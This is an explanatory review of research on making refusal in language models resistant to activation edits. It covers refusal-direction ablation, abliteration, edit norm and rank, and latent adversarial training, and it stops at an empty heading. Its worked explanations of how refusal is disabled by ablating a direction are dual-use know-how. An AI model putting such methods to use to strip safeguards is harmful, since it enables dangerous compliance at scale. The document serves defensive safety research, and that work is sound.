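# Training language models so that restoring harmful behavior takes a larger edit to their activations

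## Refusal, the residual stream and edits to activations

In safety training, developers teach a language model to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with a weapon or a fraud. They fine-tune the model, meaning they train it further on a smaller, more targeted set of examples, and often also reward it for the kinds of answers people prefer. The resulting model usually answers ordinary questions and refuses dangerous ones.

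A safety-trained model's refusals can be fragile. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can alter them before it answers. A small alteration is often enough to make the model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. An alteration with this effect is a restoration edit. The question is whether training can make the necessary edit larger. A larger edit may be harder to find. It may also do more damage to the model's other abilities, so that the model complies but answers badly.

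The problem is most pressing for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers learned in training) for anyone to download. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, point out that a company hosting its own model can filter requests, limit their rate, monitor use and withdraw access. Once the weights are public, only the safeguards inside the model remain, and anyone can attack them offline for as long as they like.

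### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both compute updates and add them to the vector at each position. The running total at a position is called the residual stream.

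Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research into how models work internally, write the total after layer ℓ as

h_ℓ = h_0 + (attention_1 + MLP_1) + … + (attention_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

where h_0 is the token's starting vector and the other terms are the updates that the layers have added so far. The equation leaves out a rescaling step inside each layer, which changes the size of the contributions more than their meaning.

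Most later work follows *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which treats the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own. Layers read from it by a linear projection and write to it by addition, and whatever one layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it. If an early layer writes a signal that a request is harmful, every later layer can use that signal. Someone editing the activations can interfere with the signal by changing the stream's total, without knowing which layer produced it.

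According to Elhage and colleagues, the residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. They also note that it has no preferred axes, meaning that rotating the whole space, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would not change the model's behavior. There is therefore no particular reason to expect any single coordinate to mean something by itself, so researchers look for directions, which usually involve many coordinates.

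### The refusal direction and how to remove it

A direction is a vector r of length one. The component of an activation h along r is the dot product r·h, which measures how far h extends along r. A direction r is a refusal direction if this component is high on requests the model refuses and low on the rest, and if changing the component changes whether the model refuses. The second condition is needed because a direction could predict refusal very well and still play no part in causing it.

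The usual estimate is the difference in means, which is the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average activation on harmless ones. *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) gives as examples requests for instructions to make a bomb and to make a cake. Averaging over many such prompts largely removes the details of topic and phrasing and leaves whatever separates the two sets. If the sets are well chosen, that is mostly harmfulness, but the estimate also includes any other systematic difference between them.

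In a two-dimensional example, suppose the average activation is (4, 4.5) on harmful prompts and (1, 0.5) on harmless ones. The difference in means is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit vector in that direction is r = (0.6, 0.8). The component along r is 6 for the harmful average and 1 for the harmless average.

Directional ablation sets the component along r to zero:

h' = h − r(r·h)

If a harmful prompt has activation h = (6, 3), its component along r is 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 3 = 6, so the part of h that lies along r is 6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.6, 4.8). Subtracting this part leaves h' = (2.4, −1.8), whose component along r is 1.44 − 1.44 = 0. This is the smallest change that brings the component to zero, and it leaves everything at right angles to r unchanged. In a real model, thousands of dimensions are at right angles to r.

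Adding or subtracting a fixed vector is a different edit, although the two are easy to confuse. The table shows both edits on three activations, with the difference in means, (3, 4), as the fixed vector.

| Activation | Component along r | After ablation | After subtracting (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 3), harmful | 6 | (2.4, −1.8), component 0 | (3, −1), component 1 |
| (3, 9), harmful | 9 | (−2.4, 1.8), component 0 | (0, 5), component 4 |
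| (1, 0.5), harmless | 1 | (0.4, −0.3), component 0 | (−2, −3.5), component −4 |

Subtraction moves every activation by the same 5 units, so the three prompts stay in the same order along r. The second harmful prompt still has a fairly high component. Ablation moves the activations by different amounts (6, 9 and 1 units) and leaves all three with the same component along r, so later layers can no longer use r to distinguish them. Addition provides the opposite test. Adding (3, 4) to the harmless activation gives the harmful average, (4, 4.5), so the model should now refuse a harmless request if r controls refusal.

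Someone who holds the weights can also build the same removal into them permanently, an edit that Brugere and colleagues and others call abliteration.

Harmless prompts can have a nonzero average component along r, as in the example, where it is 1. Yu and colleagues therefore set the component to its average on harmless prompts instead of to zero. This changes the activation (6, 3) to (3, −1), a change of 5 units, compared with 6 for plain ablation. In small early experiments, they saw performance fall markedly when they set the component to zero, possibly because this pushed activations outside their normal range. "Ablation" may therefore refer to slightly different edits in different papers, which matters when comparing edit sizes.

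### One direction in thirteen models

Work on training defenses against these edits starts from a finding that Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. In each of 13 open chat models, ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters, they found a single direction that affected refusal. When they removed it from the residual stream, the model stopped refusing harmful instructions, and when they added it, the model refused harmless ones. This indicates that the direction was both necessary and sufficient for refusal in these models.

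Arditi and colleagues presented this as an existence proof. They did not claim that their method for finding the direction was the best one, and they left open what the direction represents. The name "refusal direction" describes the effect of changing it. A signal for "this request is dangerous" and a signal for "decline this request" could both pass the two tests, and a defense might need to treat them differently.

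Finding one effective direction also does not show that it is the only one. Barez and colleagues illustrate this with refusal, which a model may represent in several places and in more complicated shapes than a line. Researchers still disagree about whether refusal has one direction or several, but extra directions have not so far given ordinary models much protection. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) removed a single difference-in-means direction from four models and tested them on 200 harmful prompts. The attack success rate, meaning the share of harmful requests that a judge finds the model complied with, rose sharply in all four. Coalson and Hong call such refusal mechanisms "fail-open", an engineering term for a system that lets everything through when one part breaks.

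Coalson and Hong also examined six kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. All six lowered the activity of the refusal direction, in one case by 83%. A training method that makes refusal less dependent on this direction could therefore also help a hosted model, whose users can only send it text.

In late 2026, much defensive research still used the working assumption that refusal runs through a single direction. Brugere and colleagues describe this as true "to first order", meaning the approximation is good enough for an attacker to rely on.

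### Adversarial training

Most of the defenses adapt an idea from image recognition. Image classifiers can fail badly after changes to a picture that are too small for a person to notice. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out to train classifiers that withstand any change from a stated set, and they wrote the goal as a min-max problem:

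min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The loss L measures how wrong the model with weights θ is on input x when the right answer is y. An adversary adds the perturbation δ from the allowed set S that makes this loss as large as possible. E averages that worst-case loss over the training examples, and the outer step adjusts θ to make the average small. In practice, training alternates between finding the worst perturbation for the current model and updating θ so that the model gives the right answer despite it.

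Finding the true worst case is generally infeasible, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent. The adversary takes a step that increases the loss, moves back to the nearest allowed point if the step has left S, and repeats until the loss stops rising. They restarted this search from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly. This gave them some confidence that no gradient-based search would do much better, though they could not exclude isolated perturbations that are worse. Their best classifier of handwritten digits stayed above 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried. Accuracy was 46% on CIFAR10, a harder set of small color photographs. They also found that robust classifiers needed considerably larger networks than ordinary ones.

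If the loss is small for every perturbation in the set S, none of them will cause the model to make an error. The method gives no such guarantee for perturbations outside S, so much depends on how the designer chooses the set.

For refusal, x is a harmful request and y is a refusal. Yu and colleagues add the perturbation to the residual stream and define S as the set of all vectors up to a chosen length. The adversary tries to make a compliant answer more likely relative to a refusal, and the model is trained to do the opposite. Adversarial training that perturbs hidden activations instead of the input is called latent adversarial training. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) developed it for language models in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*.

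The two-dimensional example shows why the choice of S matters. Suppose the toy model refuses whenever the component along r is above 3. A harmful prompt at 6 is then 3 units from compliance, and the adversary's best move is to push straight back along r. Training against pushes of up to 5 units might shift that prompt to 9, after which an editor would need a push of 6, twice as long as before. Ablation, however, has no limit on its length. It sets the component to zero whether it started at 6 or 9, and the toy model complies in both cases. To keep refusing after ablation, a model needs some basis for refusing that does not lie along r, and training against an adversary restricted to short pushes may never force it to develop one.

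### Suppression and removal

A model that has stopped producing a harmful behavior may have lost the machinery for it, or may still have that machinery in an inactive form that could be reactivated. *Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction for image classifiers trained to forget a category. It uses "deletion" to mean that the category's representations are gone from every layer, and "suppression" to mean that the middle layers still encode the category but it no longer appears in the output. Because the output looks the same in both cases, it isn't enough to tell which has happened.

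"Removal" and "suppression" have other meanings in related work. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), a paper on unlearning and policy, uses "removal" for eliminating the influence of particular training data on a model's parameters, and "suppression" for methods that act on its outputs. Directional ablation removes a component of the refusal signal. The question of whether training has removed a harmful behavior concerns whatever mechanism lets the model carry out the harmful request.

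## Measuring how large an edit must be

A defense can make the edit that restores harmful behavior "larger" in three senses. The edit norm is the length of the vector by which the edit changes an activation. The edit rank is the number of independent directions the edit must remove. The search effort is the data and computation needed to find a working edit, whatever its size. Training can increase one of these without changing the others, so it is difficult to assess a claim that a model has become harder to edit without knowing which one increased.

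### Conditions for a fair measurement

All three figures depend on how often the edited model has to comply. An edit that restores compliance on half of a set of harmful prompts may be much smaller than one that restores it on nearly all of them. A norm or a rank should therefore come with a target attack success rate.

The edited model must also still write coherently, because a large enough change to the activations will stop any model from refusing by stopping it from producing sentences at all. When Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) remove directions in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, they count a response as a success only if it no longer refuses and a judge finds it coherent. Brugere and colleagues warn that harm classifiers rate gibberish and evasive answers as safe, so a model that a defense has damaged can look robust.

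The norm of an edit should also be divided by the typical length of activations at the same layer, because the raw norm depends on the scale of the model's activations. Transformer layers rescale the residual stream before using it, so a model whose residual-stream vectors were all ten times longer could behave in exactly the same way. The edit norm would be ten times larger, but the model would be no more robust. The number of places edited also matters. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) follows the common practice of ablating a direction throughout the model but subtracting a vector at only one layer, so the lengths of the two edits are not directly comparable.

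Finally, an edit can be shared across all prompts or chosen separately for each one. The norm required for an individual prompt can never exceed the norm required for a shared vector, because the shared vector would also work for that prompt. Edit rank is informative only for shared edits. Removing the one direction in which a single activation points removes the whole activation, so the required rank is never more than one.

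Experiments give only an upper bound on the size of the smallest edit that restores harmful behavior. If a search finds a working edit of norm 6, the smallest has norm at most 6, but a better search might find one with a lower norm. A defense that only makes small edits harder to find will therefore seem to have raised the minimum norm.

A refusal direction is easy to find in ordinary models. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) repeatedly estimated one from small random samples, with a few dozen prompts of each kind. The average cosine similarity between these estimates and the direction from the whole pool was 0.96, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. A longer search can find an edit that does less harm to the model's other abilities. Wollschläger and colleagues use more computation to find directions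 by gradient descent, with a penalty for changing the model's answers to harmless requests. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, ablating their directions did about 40% less damage on average than ablating the difference in means.

For open-weight models, making a harmful edit hard to find may be the weakest kind of protection, because only one person has to find it and can then publish the edited model.

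### A worked example with four coordinates

Suppose refusal depends on four orthogonal coordinates. Each harmful prompt sets one of them to 10 and the other three to 0, and each coordinate is 10 for a quarter of the harmful prompts. Harmless prompts set all four to 0. The model refuses if any coordinate exceeds 2.

Removing the first coordinate restores compliance on a quarter of the harmful prompts. Restoring it on all of them requires removing four directions, and no choice of three is enough. Each coordinate must fall from 10 to the threshold of 2, a reduction of at least 80%, so the reductions across the four coordinates must total at least 4 × 0.8 = 3.2. If the removed directions are at right angles and have length one, the share they remove from a coordinate is the sum of their squared entries there. Each direction's squared entries add up to at most 1 over the four coordinates, so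 three directions can remove a total of at most 3. With a threshold of 2.5, the required total would be exactly 3, and three well-chosen directions would be enough. Edit rank therefore depends on the model's safety margin as well as on how many directions carry the signal.

An editor who subtracts one fixed vector from every activation has to lower all four coordinates by 8, because any of them might be active. That vector has norm √(4 × 8²) = 16. An editor who can choose a different vector for each prompt has to lower only the active coordinate, so the norm is 8. Each harmful activation has norm 10, so the relative norms of the two edits are 1.6 and 0.8.

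The fixed vector turns (10, 0, 0, 0) into (2, −8, −8, −8), which puts three coordinates far outside their normal range. A real model might lose coherence before the edit reached its full length. The size of the edit also depends on how many of the prompts the model must comply with. If three quarters is enough, the rank falls from 4 to 3 and the fixed vector's norm from 16 to about 13.9.

If all harmful prompts share one coordinate, again with a value of 10, ablating one direction is enough, and subtraction needs a vector of norm 8 whether or not that vector is fixed.

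In a third model, every harmful prompt has the activation (5, 5, 5, 5), which is also 10 units long, and the model refuses when the sum of the coordinates exceeds 4. Spreading the signal over four coordinates does not by itself make the model harder to edit than when the signal occupied one. The sum has to fall from 20 to 4, and subtracting 4 from each coordinate does this with an edit of norm √(4 × 4²) = 8. Removing the single direction (½, ½, ½, ½) brings the sum to 0. The residual stream has no preferred axes, so this direction could just as well have been a coordinate. The first model was harder to edit because different prompts relied on different directions, and any one of those directions was enough to trigger refusal.

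Extra directions can reduce the size of the edit needed to restore harmful behavior. For example, if every prompt has coordinates (5, 5, 5, 5) and the model refuses only when all four exceed 2, lowering one coordinate by 3 is enough to stop it from refusing.

| Harmful activations | Model refuses if | Directions to remove | Norm, one fixed vector | Norm, one vector per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
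| 10 on one of four coordinates | any coordinate exceeds 2 | 4 | 16 | 8 |
| 10 on the same coordinate | that coordinate exceeds 2 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | the sum exceeds 4 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | all four coordinates exceed 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The table does not show how much searching it takes to find an edit, but the model in the first row shows how this can differ from the edit's size. The average harmful activation there is (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5), so the difference in means points along (½, ½, ½, ½). Ablating this direction changes (10, 0, 0, 0) to (7.5, −2.5, −2.5, −2.5), and the model still refuses. To ablate successfully, the editor has to discover that the prompts fall into four groups. Subtraction works without knowing the groups, because a vector of length 16 along the same estimated direction is enough.

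### Stable rank and shares of variance

Measuring edit rank directly means testing many combinations of directions on a running model. It is cheaper to compute a statistic of the activations. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, builds a matrix M with one row per harmful prompt, each row being the prompt's activation minus the average harmless activation. The stable rank of M is

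sr(M) = ‖M‖_F² / ‖M‖₂² = (s₁² + s₂² + …) / s₁²

The numerator of the stable rank, the squared Frobenius norm, is the sum of the squares of all the matrix's entries. It also equals the sum of the squared singular values s₁, s₂ and so on, in descending order. The denominator, s₁², is the most that any single direction can contribute to that sum. The stable rank is 1 if all the rows lie along one line, and k if the sum is divided evenly among k perpendicular directions.

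For the four models in the table, the stable ranks are 4, 1, 1 and 1, the same as the edit ranks. But the two measures can easily differ. If 70% of the harmful prompts in the first model used one coordinate and 10% used each of the other three, the stable rank would fall to 1/0.7, or about 1.4, but restoring compliance on every prompt would still take four directions.

Stable rank can also overestimate the number of directions an edit must remove. Suppose one coordinate determines whether the model refuses and equals 10 on every harmful prompt, while three others encode the topic and independently take the values 10 and −10 equally often. The stable rank is 4, but removing the refusal direction alone is enough to restore the harmful behavior.

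Shares of variance have a similar weakness. Principal component analysis subtracts the average activation and then ranks directions by how much the activations vary along them. In the topic example, the coordinate that determines refusal has the same value for every harmful prompt, so the three topic coordinates account for all of the variance among those prompts. A report that three components explain 90% of the variance therefore does not show that refusal has about three dimensions.

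Stable rank and variance describe where activations lie, but not what the model does with them. The models in the last two rows of the table have identical harmful activations, and so identical stable ranks and variances, but one needs an edit more than twice as long as the other.

Labunets measured stable ranks of roughly 1 to 3 in OLMo-2-0425-1B-Instruct, a model with about one billion parameters, using 60 harmful prompts at a time. These values may be low partly because every row of M is measured from the harmless average, so a large difference in means appears in every row and pulls the stable rank toward 1, even if the prompts differ a good deal among themselves. Ablating a single direction had weaker effects when the stable rank was higher, including after fine-tuning on more varied refusals. Labunets did not study edits that remove several directions, so these experiments link stable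 rank to resistance against a rank-one edit but do not measure how many directions a successful edit would need to remove.

### Whether refusal is one-dimensional

Arditi and colleagues found one direction whose removal disabled refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues disputed the conclusion that refusal therefore has a single direction. They searched the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 model families for whole regions of effective directions, which they call concept cones. A cone consists of every combination

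r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one above 0

where the basis vectors b₁ to b_N are at right angles to one another. Every direction in the cone should pass two tests. Adding more of it should make refusal steadily more likely, and ablating it should make the model answer harmful prompts while its behavior on harmless ones stays normal.

Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. To check a cone, they drew 256 directions from it and ablated each one separately. The worst directions became much less effective as the cones gained dimensions, and this happened at fewer dimensions in small models than in large ones. This may be because a residual stream with more dimensions has room for more distinct directions. The residual stream has 5,120 dimensions in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter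 version.

If ablating any single direction in a five-dimensional cone disables refusal, the edit rank is one, and the cone's extra dimensions only give an editor more directions to choose from. The last model in the table has this structure. If r is any direction whose entries are all zero or positive, ablating it leaves the activation with no component along r, so the entries of r times the matching coordinates add up to 0. At least one coordinate must then be 0 or below, and the model complies. These directions form a four-dimensional cone, but an editor needs to ablate only one of the directions. The fail-open refusal that Coalson and Hong found in real models behaves the same way.

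When two directions are at right angles, ablating one leaves the other's component unchanged at the point of the edit but can change it in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for a refusal direction at right angles to the difference in means, then ablated each in turn. Removing either one weakened the other in later layers, because the layers in between compute new updates from the altered activations.

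They therefore propose a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions are representationally independent if ablating either one doesn't change the cosine similarity between the activations and the other direction at any layer they examine. By training for this property, they found several more directions, each independent of the difference in means and of all the directions found before it. Ablating any of them worked better than ablating a random direction, though the directions found later were less effective than the earlier ones.

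Wollschläger and colleagues also removed several independent directions at once from the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. The attack success rate rose with each added direction, and with four or more it exceeded the rate from ablating the difference-in-means direction. Removing several difference-in-means directions taken from different layers produced no such gain. This is good evidence that the independent directions affect different parts of the refusal mechanism. It does not show that an editor needs four directions, because removing the difference-in-means direction alone achieves most of the same effect. They also note that they optimized all their directions toward the same target responses, which may have kept them from finding mechanisms that differ more.

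Joad and colleagues accept that there are many refusal directions but doubt that they give separate control. They estimated one direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal or non-compliance, ranging from hate speech and crime to incomplete questions and requests that treat the model as a person. Cosine similarities between the directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly at right angles. When they steered three models by adding these directions, all 11 produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. For example, directions from the crime and hate-speech prompts produced moral judgments, while those from incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion.

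Some of this similarity comes from strong steering. At the greatest strength tested on Gemma 2, the model refused nearly everything regardless of the direction added, so there was little room for a difference. At a lower strength, over-refusal ranged from 38% to 82% depending on the direction. The directions lead to much the same trade-off, but not all at the same norm.

Ablation gave less uniform results. Joad and colleagues tested each direction on prompts from all 11 categories and counted how many refusals disappeared. In Gemma 2, the best of the 11 directions removed 14% of refusals and most removed less than 2%. In Qwen, the range was from about 1% to 74%. A single direction estimated from a mixture of all 11 categories removed 81% of refusals in Gemma 2, 70% in Llama 3 and 87% in Qwen. For a target of around 70%, the edit rank over all these kinds of refusal is therefore still one,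 but the search for that direction has to use examples from across the categories.

Joad and colleagues attribute the pattern to a core of features shared across categories. They decomposed the activations with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to express an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For each category, they listed the 1,000 features that most clearly separated refused harmful prompts from answered harmless ones. Nearly 900 features appeared on all 11 lists. This overlap is large, though it may be somewhat inflated because most of the categories used the same harmless prompts for comparison.

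Wang and colleagues come closer to measuring edit rank. They define steering dimensionality as the size of the smallest subspace that reliably controls a behavior. Adding the subspace's directions must induce the behavior, removing them must suppress it, and further directions must bring little improvement. They tested subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For harmful requests one dimension was enough, and because no behavior can have a rank below one, this upper bound is exact. Three different extraction methods each found a direction that worked.

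By contrast, even five directions did not reliably control refusal when the model was instructed to refuse every request, including harmless ones such as a question about nuclear fission. Removing three or more directions from the Qwen model began to make its output incoherent. Wang and colleagues tried only the subspaces that their three methods produced, so another five-dimensional subspace might work. But the result suggests that ordinary models can already refuse in a way that a few directions do not control, and that safety training has not produced this kind of refusal for harmful requests. The instruction may make the difference because it stays in the prompt, where later layers can keep attending to it.

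The disagreement is therefore mostly about how models represent refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues have shown that several directions influence refusal in partly separate ways, and Joad and colleagues have shown that many directions share most of their components. Neither result implies that an ordinary model's edit rank, which a defense has to raise, is much above one.

### Compliance as a function of edit norm

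The most direct evidence that a defense works by raising the edit norm an attack needs would be a plot of the attack success rate of the strongest coherent edit at each norm, before and after defensive training. A successful defense would shift the curve to the right, so that the same success rate required a larger edit. Very few studies include a plot like this, and none appears to do so for optimized edits to the residual stream, with norms given relative to the norm of the activations.

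Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) come closest to measuring how large an edit must be in *Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs*. They studied methods that speed up a model by computing its activations less exactly. To imitate the resulting errors, they added random noise inside the MLP modules of ten safety-trained models. They then plotted harmful compliance and perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, against the size of the noise.

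As the noise increased, compliance first rose and then fell in all ten models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the attack success rate rose from 0.19% to a peak of 69%, while perplexity went from 8.05 to 14.79. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, it rose from 1.3% to 57%, and perplexity barely changed. With more noise, perplexity rose sharply and the models produced strings of symbols or repeated words, so the success rate dropped. An evaluator who tested only very large noise would have concluded that these models were safe.

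Zhang and colleagues then trained the models to prefer safe answers while adding the amount of noise that had done the most damage to their early layers. Afterward, compliance stayed low at every noise level tested, including those above the earlier peak. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the attack success rate under noise was 0.19%, compared with 62% after similar training without noise. Training with noise only 10% larger left the rate at 46%. If that sensitivity is real, the defense is tuned very closely to one noise level.

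These are the fullest before-and-after curves available, but they are weak evidence about deliberate edits. Random noise spreads over every dimension, so in a space of 4,096 dimensions it typically has only about 1/64 of its length along any given direction, because √4,096 = 64. To move an activation 8 units along a refusal direction by chance, the noise would have to be around 500 units long, whereas a deliberate edit needs to be only 8 units long. A model can therefore become very resistant to random noise while the length of the shortest edit that restores harmful behavior hardly changes.

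*Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the direction of an edit matters by comparing random perturbations of the activations with perturbations guided by the model's gradients, both scaled in the same way. At the most vulnerable layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, random perturbations succeeded on 41% of harmful prompts and guided ones on 82%. The scaling gives each perturbation the same mean and standard deviation as the activation it disturbs, so its relative norm is 1. That is larger than the 0.8 needed for individual prompts in the four-coordinate example, although Gu and colleagues describe such shifts as minor.

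They also trained models against random perturbations of this size. The perturbations' success rate at the most vulnerable layer fell from 36% to 13% in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, but only from 35% to 30% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Because they tested only one size, the lower success rate could mean that a working edit now has to be larger, or that fewer random directions work at the same size.

*Aligned but Fragile* (2026) adds a partial curve for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose attack success rate rose as the activation noise grew stronger. A later stage of robustness training lowered the rate in most of the perturbed settings. This test also used noise rather than an optimized edit.

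Brugere and colleagues let the attacker choose the layer, strength and number of directions instead of fixing the size of the edit. They score each defense against the strongest edit that leaves the output coherent. This is a harder test than using any single norm, and it is closer to what an open-weight model would face. A low harm score means that none of the edits they tried worked well, but it does not show whether a working edit would need a larger norm, remove more directions or just take more effort to find.

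## Latent adversarial training

Zhang and colleagues trained against random noise, which mostly pushes activations in directions that have little to do with refusal. Latent adversarial training (LAT) instead uses an optimizer to search for the perturbation, within a set length, that makes the model behave worst. This perturbation is much closer to a deliberate edit, so LAT looks like a natural way to raise the edit norm.

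An early paper on LAT for language models, *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze et al., 2024), aimed to help models cope with inputs that developers had not thought to test, such as new jailbreaks or hidden trigger phrases. It states that it is not trying to stop an attacker who can access the activations. There are too many possible prompts to search through, but a model's hidden layers represent prompts in a more compressed form, so a failure that is hard to find by varying the text may be easier to find by varying the activations. The optimizer can also reach activations that no prompt would produce.

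### One training step

A training step for refusal usually starts with a harmful prompt, a refusal and a compliant answer. The model processes the prompt up to the layer under attack. With the weights fixed, an optimizer then searches for a perturbation δ to add to that layer's activations before they pass to the remaining layers.

The search uses projected gradient descent, as in Mądry and colleagues' work on images. If an iteration makes δ longer than the perturbation budget ε, the projection shortens it without turning it:

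δ ← δ × min(1, ε / ‖δ‖)

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the refusal direction was r = (0.6, 0.8), and the toy model refused whenever the component along r was above 3. The harmful activation (6, 3) has a component of 6. Suppose the budget is 4 and each iteration moves δ by 1.5 units in the direction −r. After three iterations δ is 4.5 units long, so the projection shortens it to 4, which gives δ = (−2.4, −3.2). The perturbed activation is (3.6, −0.2). Its component along r is 2, which is below the threshold of 3, so the model complies.

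Training now holds δ fixed and adjusts the weights so that the model refuses despite it. The early layers could push harmful prompts farther along r, the later layers could start refusing at a lower threshold, or the model could develop a separate basis for refusing. Any of these changes would satisfy the loss equally well. The first two would raise the edit norm but leave the edit rank at one, because ablating r would still restore compliance.

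Once the weights have changed, the old perturbation is unlikely to be the worst one, so each step begins with a new search. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) ran 16 iterations of the search and then four weight updates at each step. Like many others who use LAT, they trained only a small set of added weights, called an adapter.

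### Untargeted and targeted adversaries

Casper and colleagues' objective is the min-max problem from image classification, with the perturbation moved to a hidden layer:

min over θ of Σ_i max over ‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x_i) + δ_i), y_i)

Here f denotes the layers before the perturbation, g the layers after it, x_i a training input, and y_i the desired output. The adversary is untargeted, meaning that it is optimized to make the desired output unlikely, not to produce any particular alternative. This makes it suitable for finding unforeseen failures, because it doesn't require examples of them.

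For refusal, it can waste the adversary's effort. Suppose the optimizer finds two perturbations that change a model's behavior on a harmful prompt as follows.

| Output | Probability with no perturbation | With perturbation A | With perturbation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Compliance | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Nonsense | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The untargeted loss is −log P(refusal), which is 3.0 for perturbation A and 2.3 for perturbation B. The adversary maximizes this loss, so it selects A, and the model learns to withstand a perturbation that makes it produce nonsense, although B is the one that resembles a restoration edit. Casper and colleagues reduce the risk of selecting perturbations like A by clipping perturbed activations to the range of the unperturbed activations in the same batch, but clipping does not direct the search toward compliance.

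Sheshadri and colleagues direct it there with a targeted adversary, which minimizes

L_attack = −log P(harmful answer | x, δ) − log(1 − P(refusal | x, δ))

This loss is 3.05 for A and 0.27 for B, so the targeted adversary picks B. The model then minimizes the same expression with the two answers swapped, plus a term for ordinary behavior:

L_model = −log P(refusal | x, δ) − log(1 − P(harmful answer | x, δ)) + L_benign

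Without L_benign, a model could do well in training by refusing everything. Sheshadri and colleagues always compute this term on harmless prompts, without any perturbation. For Llama-2-7B-chat, they used the usual fine-tuning loss on a set of ordinary conversations. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they used the KL divergence, which measures how much the new model's predicted probabilities differ from the original model's. They found that the KL version generally worked better.

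In the refusal experiments, the adversary perturbs the residual stream at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together. Sheshadri and colleagues chose four evenly spaced layers by trial and error, after finding that perturbing several layers typically worked better than perturbing one. The perturbation at each layer has its own L2 bound, which limits its Euclidean length. The adversary perturbs only the prompt tokens, because its loss is based on the harmful answer and the model's loss is based on the refusal, and the two answers consist of different tokens.

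Sheshadri and colleagues also trained a version with an untargeted adversary, which tried only to prevent a refusal. It resisted most jailbreaks about as well as the targeted version or slightly worse, but it did much worse when the attacker wrote the opening words of the model's answer or added a string of text found by an optimizer. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) reports a similar gap. The attack success rate, averaged over six kinds of jailbreak, was 32.6% with no defense, 18.2% with LAT and 7.5% with targeted LAT.

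### Perturbing the embeddings

A related method perturbs the model's input embeddings, the vectors looked up for each token before the first layer. These are the starting values of the residual stream, so the method amounts to LAT at layer zero. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) developed it for chat models in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, mainly to save computation. An earlier method, R2D2, trained models on jailbreak text that it kept optimizing during training, which took thousands of model evaluations for each new example. The embedding method needed ten forward and ten backward passes per example, and the whole training run used at least 299 times less computation than R2D2's.

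The adversary can move each token's embedding by at most 5–10% of the average embedding length, depending on the model. The adversary is targeted, and the loss again raises the probability of a refusal and lowers that of a harmful answer. One variant adds ordinary conversations to preserve usefulness. The other, called CAPO, compares the model's preferences with those of the original model and doesn't need these conversations.

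Both variants made models more resistant to jailbreak prompts, although training included no such prompts. With CAPO, the small model Phi-3-Mini resisted every attack in the main tests, which used 40 harmful requests. Fine-tuning Gemma in the same way but without perturbations did not make it more robust, so the improvement came from the perturbations. A single large search step protected Gemma about as well as ten small ones but reduced its usefulness slightly more. Larger budgets made the model more robust but less capable.

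Perturbing hidden layers should in theory protect better against ablation than perturbing embeddings, although the one direct comparison, described below, does not straightforwardly support this. Embedding perturbations train the model only indirectly against edits to its middle layers, because they can produce only those middle-layer activations that the early layers compute from slightly altered embeddings. Someone who edits the residual stream at layer 14 can set it to values that no such alteration would produce.

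### Jailbreak results

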